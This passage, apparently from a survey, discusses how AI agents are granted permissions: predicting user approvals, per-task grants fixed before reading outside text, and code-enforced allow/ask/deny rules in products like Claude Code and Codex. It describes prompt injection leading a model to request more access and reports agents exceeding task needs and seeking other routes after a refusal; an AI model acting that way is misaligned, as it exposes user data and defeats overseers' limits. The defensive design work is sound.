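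Another option is to predict which permissions the user would grant. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people make these decisions so that a system could make them for them. A quarter of its permission questions were about data that the task didn't need. Predictions could spare users many prompts, but a system that learned from careless approvals might repeat them.

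Granting rights for a single task would avoid both long-lasting permissions and constant requests for the user's approval. The host would work out what the task needs, grant only that and withdraw it at the end. It should decide what to grant before the model reads any outside text, because otherwise a prompt injection could lead the model to request more. This is difficult in the Lisbon example because the user's request doesn't include the conference dates, so the host can't limit calendar access to those days until the assistant has read the email.

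The host could first have a model without tools extract the dates from the invitation, as in FIDES, and then allow access to those days in the calendar. A malicious invitation could still supply the wrong dates, but it couldn't add permission to send email. Nobody has shown that this works for the wide range of requests people make to a general assistant.

The host's own code would have to enforce the limits. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did more than the task required. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so blocking one tool may not be enough if another can do the same thing.

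### What agent products offered in 2026

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared research proposals with five products: the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser. One theme in the proposals was enforcing permissions with ordinary code, which is more predictable than having a model judge each action. It found that the products rarely emphasised this approach.

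Coding agents have some of this isolation. Yan reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, enforces "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules in the application itself, and that these can cover tools, commands, folders, web domains and MCP servers. Claude Code also supports sandboxing and has an automatic mode in which a model reviews actions. Codex combines approval settings and fixed policies with a sandbox provided by the operating system. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI both distinguish approval for a single action from approval for a session or longer.

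These controls determine which actions an agent may take. A rule for a travel server could allow its search tool and refuse its booking tool. As Yan describes them, the rules don't depend on which tool supplied the data in a call. A permitted flight search could therefore include the hospital appointment, unless the user, the reviewing model or a rule on that tool's inputs caught it.
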